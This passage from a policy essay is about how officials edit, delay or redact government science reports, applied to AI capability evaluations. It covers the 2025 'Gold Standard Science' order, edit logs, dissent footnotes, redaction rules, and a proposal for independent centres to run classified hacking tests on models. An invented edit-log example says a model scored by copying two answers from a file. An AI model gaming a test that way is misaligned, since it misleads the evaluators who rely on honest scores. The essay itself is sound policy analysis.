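The British rule has exceptions, which ONS publishes. Its list includes letters granting the Bank of England early access in 2024. HM Treasury (2017) explained that its ministers would no longer see the public finance figures early, but the few staff who helped compile and check them would. An AI institute could similarly let a company's engineers or an intelligence specialist check a draft for errors, publish their names, and have ministers read the report when everyone else does.

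### Scientific integrity and the "Gold Standard" order

Scientists at most US agencies have neither a law like EIA's nor a British-style limit on early access. They rely on scientific-integrity policies, which are agency rules against falsifying or misrepresenting research. Enforcement has been weak. The Census Project's *White House Report on Government Interference with Science* summarises a 2022 review that used the 2020 census as an example. The review found that nobody had been held accountable for the proposed citizenship question or for the government's refusal to give the Census Bureau more time.

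President Trump's May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, returned agencies to their January 2021 scientific integrity policies until they wrote new ones. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) notes that the policies the order set aside had aimed to reduce political interference.

Supporters read the order as a demand for honesty. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) promises science that is "clear about errors and uncertainties". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* (2025) also welcomes the order's protection for dissenting opinions.

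Under the order, employees should communicate uncertainty and must document it, including how it builds up through a model. These duties apply to everyone who communicates science, whatever their job, so a press officer who deleted "29% to 48%" from the invented hacking result would seem to break the order. An agency also needs written permission from its head to withhold the models behind influential findings under the usual exemption for internal deliberations.

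Critics focus on enforcement. FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, objects in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that the order contains nothing to prevent interference before publication and lets a political appointee decide which findings need to be "corrected". Barbati-Dajches (2025), in *Trump’s Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, calls the order a "smoke screen" for a political agenda.

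A senior appointee runs the process for handling violations and can have scientific information corrected or refer staff for discipline. The appointee may consult scientists but does not have to. This is normally the only process available, so a scientist who accuses one appointee of deleting a caveat must take the complaint to another appointee.

The appointee can correct findings only in response to a violation, and must follow the procedures of an existing law on the quality of government information. But some of the duties are vague enough to make violations easy to allege. For instance, employees should generally avoid relying on "overly precautionary" assumptions. In the preamble's three main examples, on school closures, whales and climate scenarios, Trump thought an agency had exaggerated a danger.

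AI testers could easily face the same charge. They often assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and a target with no active defenders, because they want to know the most a model can do. An appointee could call these assumptions overly precautionary and soften the result, claiming that this is more honest about uncertainty.

Supporters' view of the standards is compatible with critics' view of who enforces them. Having a panel of scientists outside the chain of command enforce the same standards would address most of the criticism. The standards themselves are optional for national security work.

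| Arrangement | Wording | Timing | Choice to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA's law | No outside approval, but the Administrator can cut | Sets how often some reports appear, not the date | Some reports are compulsory, if EIA has the staff |
| British statistics rules | Ministers see only the final version | Scheduled release times | A missing release is obvious |
| 2025 "Gold Standard" order | Requires honest uncertainty, enforced by an appointee | "Timely", with no deadline | Influential findings, with exceptions for security and confidentiality |

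### Keeping approval but exposing the edits

Governments may refuse to give up sign-off, especially over research with security implications. They could still let outsiders see what it changed.

The most revealing method is to release the draft and the officials' comments with the final report. Researchers could trace 886 changes to an IPCC summary because they had the earlier versions, whereas the White House's edits to climate reports came out only after Congress demanded the documents. However, officials who know their comments will be published may telephone instead, and scientists may soften the text before the first official draft exists. An agency could reduce this early softening by saving the first complete version before anyone outside the testing team sees it. Testers could also agree before the test on the wording that each result would justify.

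An edit log is less work for readers. For the invented hacking result, it might look like this:

| Draft | Approved text | Who asked | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "38 of 100" | "36 of 100" | Technical reviewer | The model copied two answers from a file |
| "would probably give real help" | "may give real help" | Political appointee | Nobody has tested the model with human attackers |

The stated reasons let readers see that the first edit is a correction and that the second is open to argument. The lack of a human study is a good reason to lower the confidence level, but it does not show that help is less probable. Readers could not tell the two edits apart in this way from a bare list of changes, or from a log that gave "clarity" as the reason for everything. The IPCC's written list of consistency changes to its chapters is a limited version of a log that records edits with their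 reasons.

Recording dissent preserves a judgement that the approver has overruled. The *International AI Safety Report* has offered this option to government nominees who disagree with the scientists. A report that officials control needs a footnote where the scientists can give their own assessment without the approver being able to delete it. IPCC authors asked for such a footnote in Brussels in 2007 but did not get it. Under the 2025 order, agencies should provide for dissenting views in their integrity policies, but they do not have to print them. The footnote should also identify the dissenters' expertise. In the Iraq white paper, the phrase "some believe" concealed that the doubters included the government's own nuclear specialists. Junior scientists may be afraid to sign such a footnote, so its absence would not prove that they agreed.

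Officials could also approve a short summary and leave the technical report to the scientists. In 2014, this arrangement kept emissions figures that had been deleted from the IPCC's summary available in its chapters. However, few people will work through hundreds of tables, such as those EIA published in 2025, to find out what they mean. The technical report therefore needs its own plain statement of the risk and its uncertainty, which officials cannot remove.

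### Deciding what to redact

All these methods are harder to use when an evaluation contains secrets. Attack methods, test questions and confidential details of a company's model can justify a redacted version, but they seldom justify withholding the conclusion. The invented finding could appear like this:

> The model completed 38 of 100 hacking tasks (95% interval 29% to 48%). [The task descriptions are withheld to protect the test.] The score is a lower bound, and the target systems had no active defenders. The model would probably give real help to a modestly skilled attacker against poorly protected networks (medium confidence). The withheld material does not change this judgement.

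A hospital with an old network can learn from this version that it should improve its defences, without the version giving an attacker much useful information. The last sentence matters because readers of Britain's Iraq dossier could easily have imagined the secret evidence was stronger than it was.

Who makes the redactions matters as much as the rules for making them. An official who can veto the report and also decides what is secret can remove an inconvenient caveat by calling it "sensitive". It would be safer to let a security reviewer delete passages but not rewrite them, and to require a stated reason for each deletion. A second reviewer with security clearance, from outside the department, could then check that the public version gives the same impression of the risk as the full one. The company that supplied the model could object to the release of its trade secrets, but not to the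 report's conclusion.

In a few cases the conclusion itself may be dangerous to publish, for instance if it would direct criminals to a downloadable model before defenders had fixed the flaws the model can exploit. Delaying publication until a fixed date would deal with that, but an open-ended delay would let officials keep the control over timing they have now.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed hacking tests classified but publishing a simpler threshold for which models need review. Export controls on computer chips similarly use public measures such as processor speed. Developers would then know whether to expect a review, and outsiders could see whether the government had missed a model. New agreements with companies would also need to allow publication. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's earlier agreements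 with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### Independent assessors for secret tests

Iris Liu, a policy fellow, proposes a different safeguard in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026. Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the secret threshold for hacking ability and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside could catch a mistake.

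Under the proposal, the Department of Defense would hire existing federally funded research centres to test models. These centres are nonprofit organisations, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the government and already handle classified material. A developer would give one of them access to a model, and the centre would run the tests and keep full logs and code. It would then send the government a classified report on its methods, results and limitations, rating the model on each standard as exceeding the threshold, not exceeding it, or "undetermined". The NSA director would still make the final decision.

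The "undetermined" option is valuable because testers limited to yes or no would have to hide their uncertainty. The separate record would also constrain the director. If the centre reported that a model exceeded the threshold and the director decided otherwise, an inspector or a congressional committee with clearance could ask why.

The centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. Their contracts limit outside work, so developers could not buy a favourable result. But the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would pay for the tests, and Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated". The reports would also stay classified, so the proposal protects nothing that the public can read. Publishing the three-way outcome, the main caveats and whether the director had followed the assessment would fix much of this without revealing how the tests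 work.

The fuller text in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) gives rough costs of $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million for each later year. The centres would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so each evaluation would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million after the first year. The work would need an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Department of Defense to buy from such centres. Liu calls the staffing estimate "very general and hypothetical" and recommends a one-year pilot if the full sum is not available.

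Even the lowest first-year estimate is three times the $10 million that CAISI receives each year. Liu considered giving the job to CAISI but doubted it had enough staff to finish evaluations within the order's 30 days. More money could solve the staffing problem, but not Liu's other objection, which is that the executive order leaves authority with national security agencies and CAISI isn't one.
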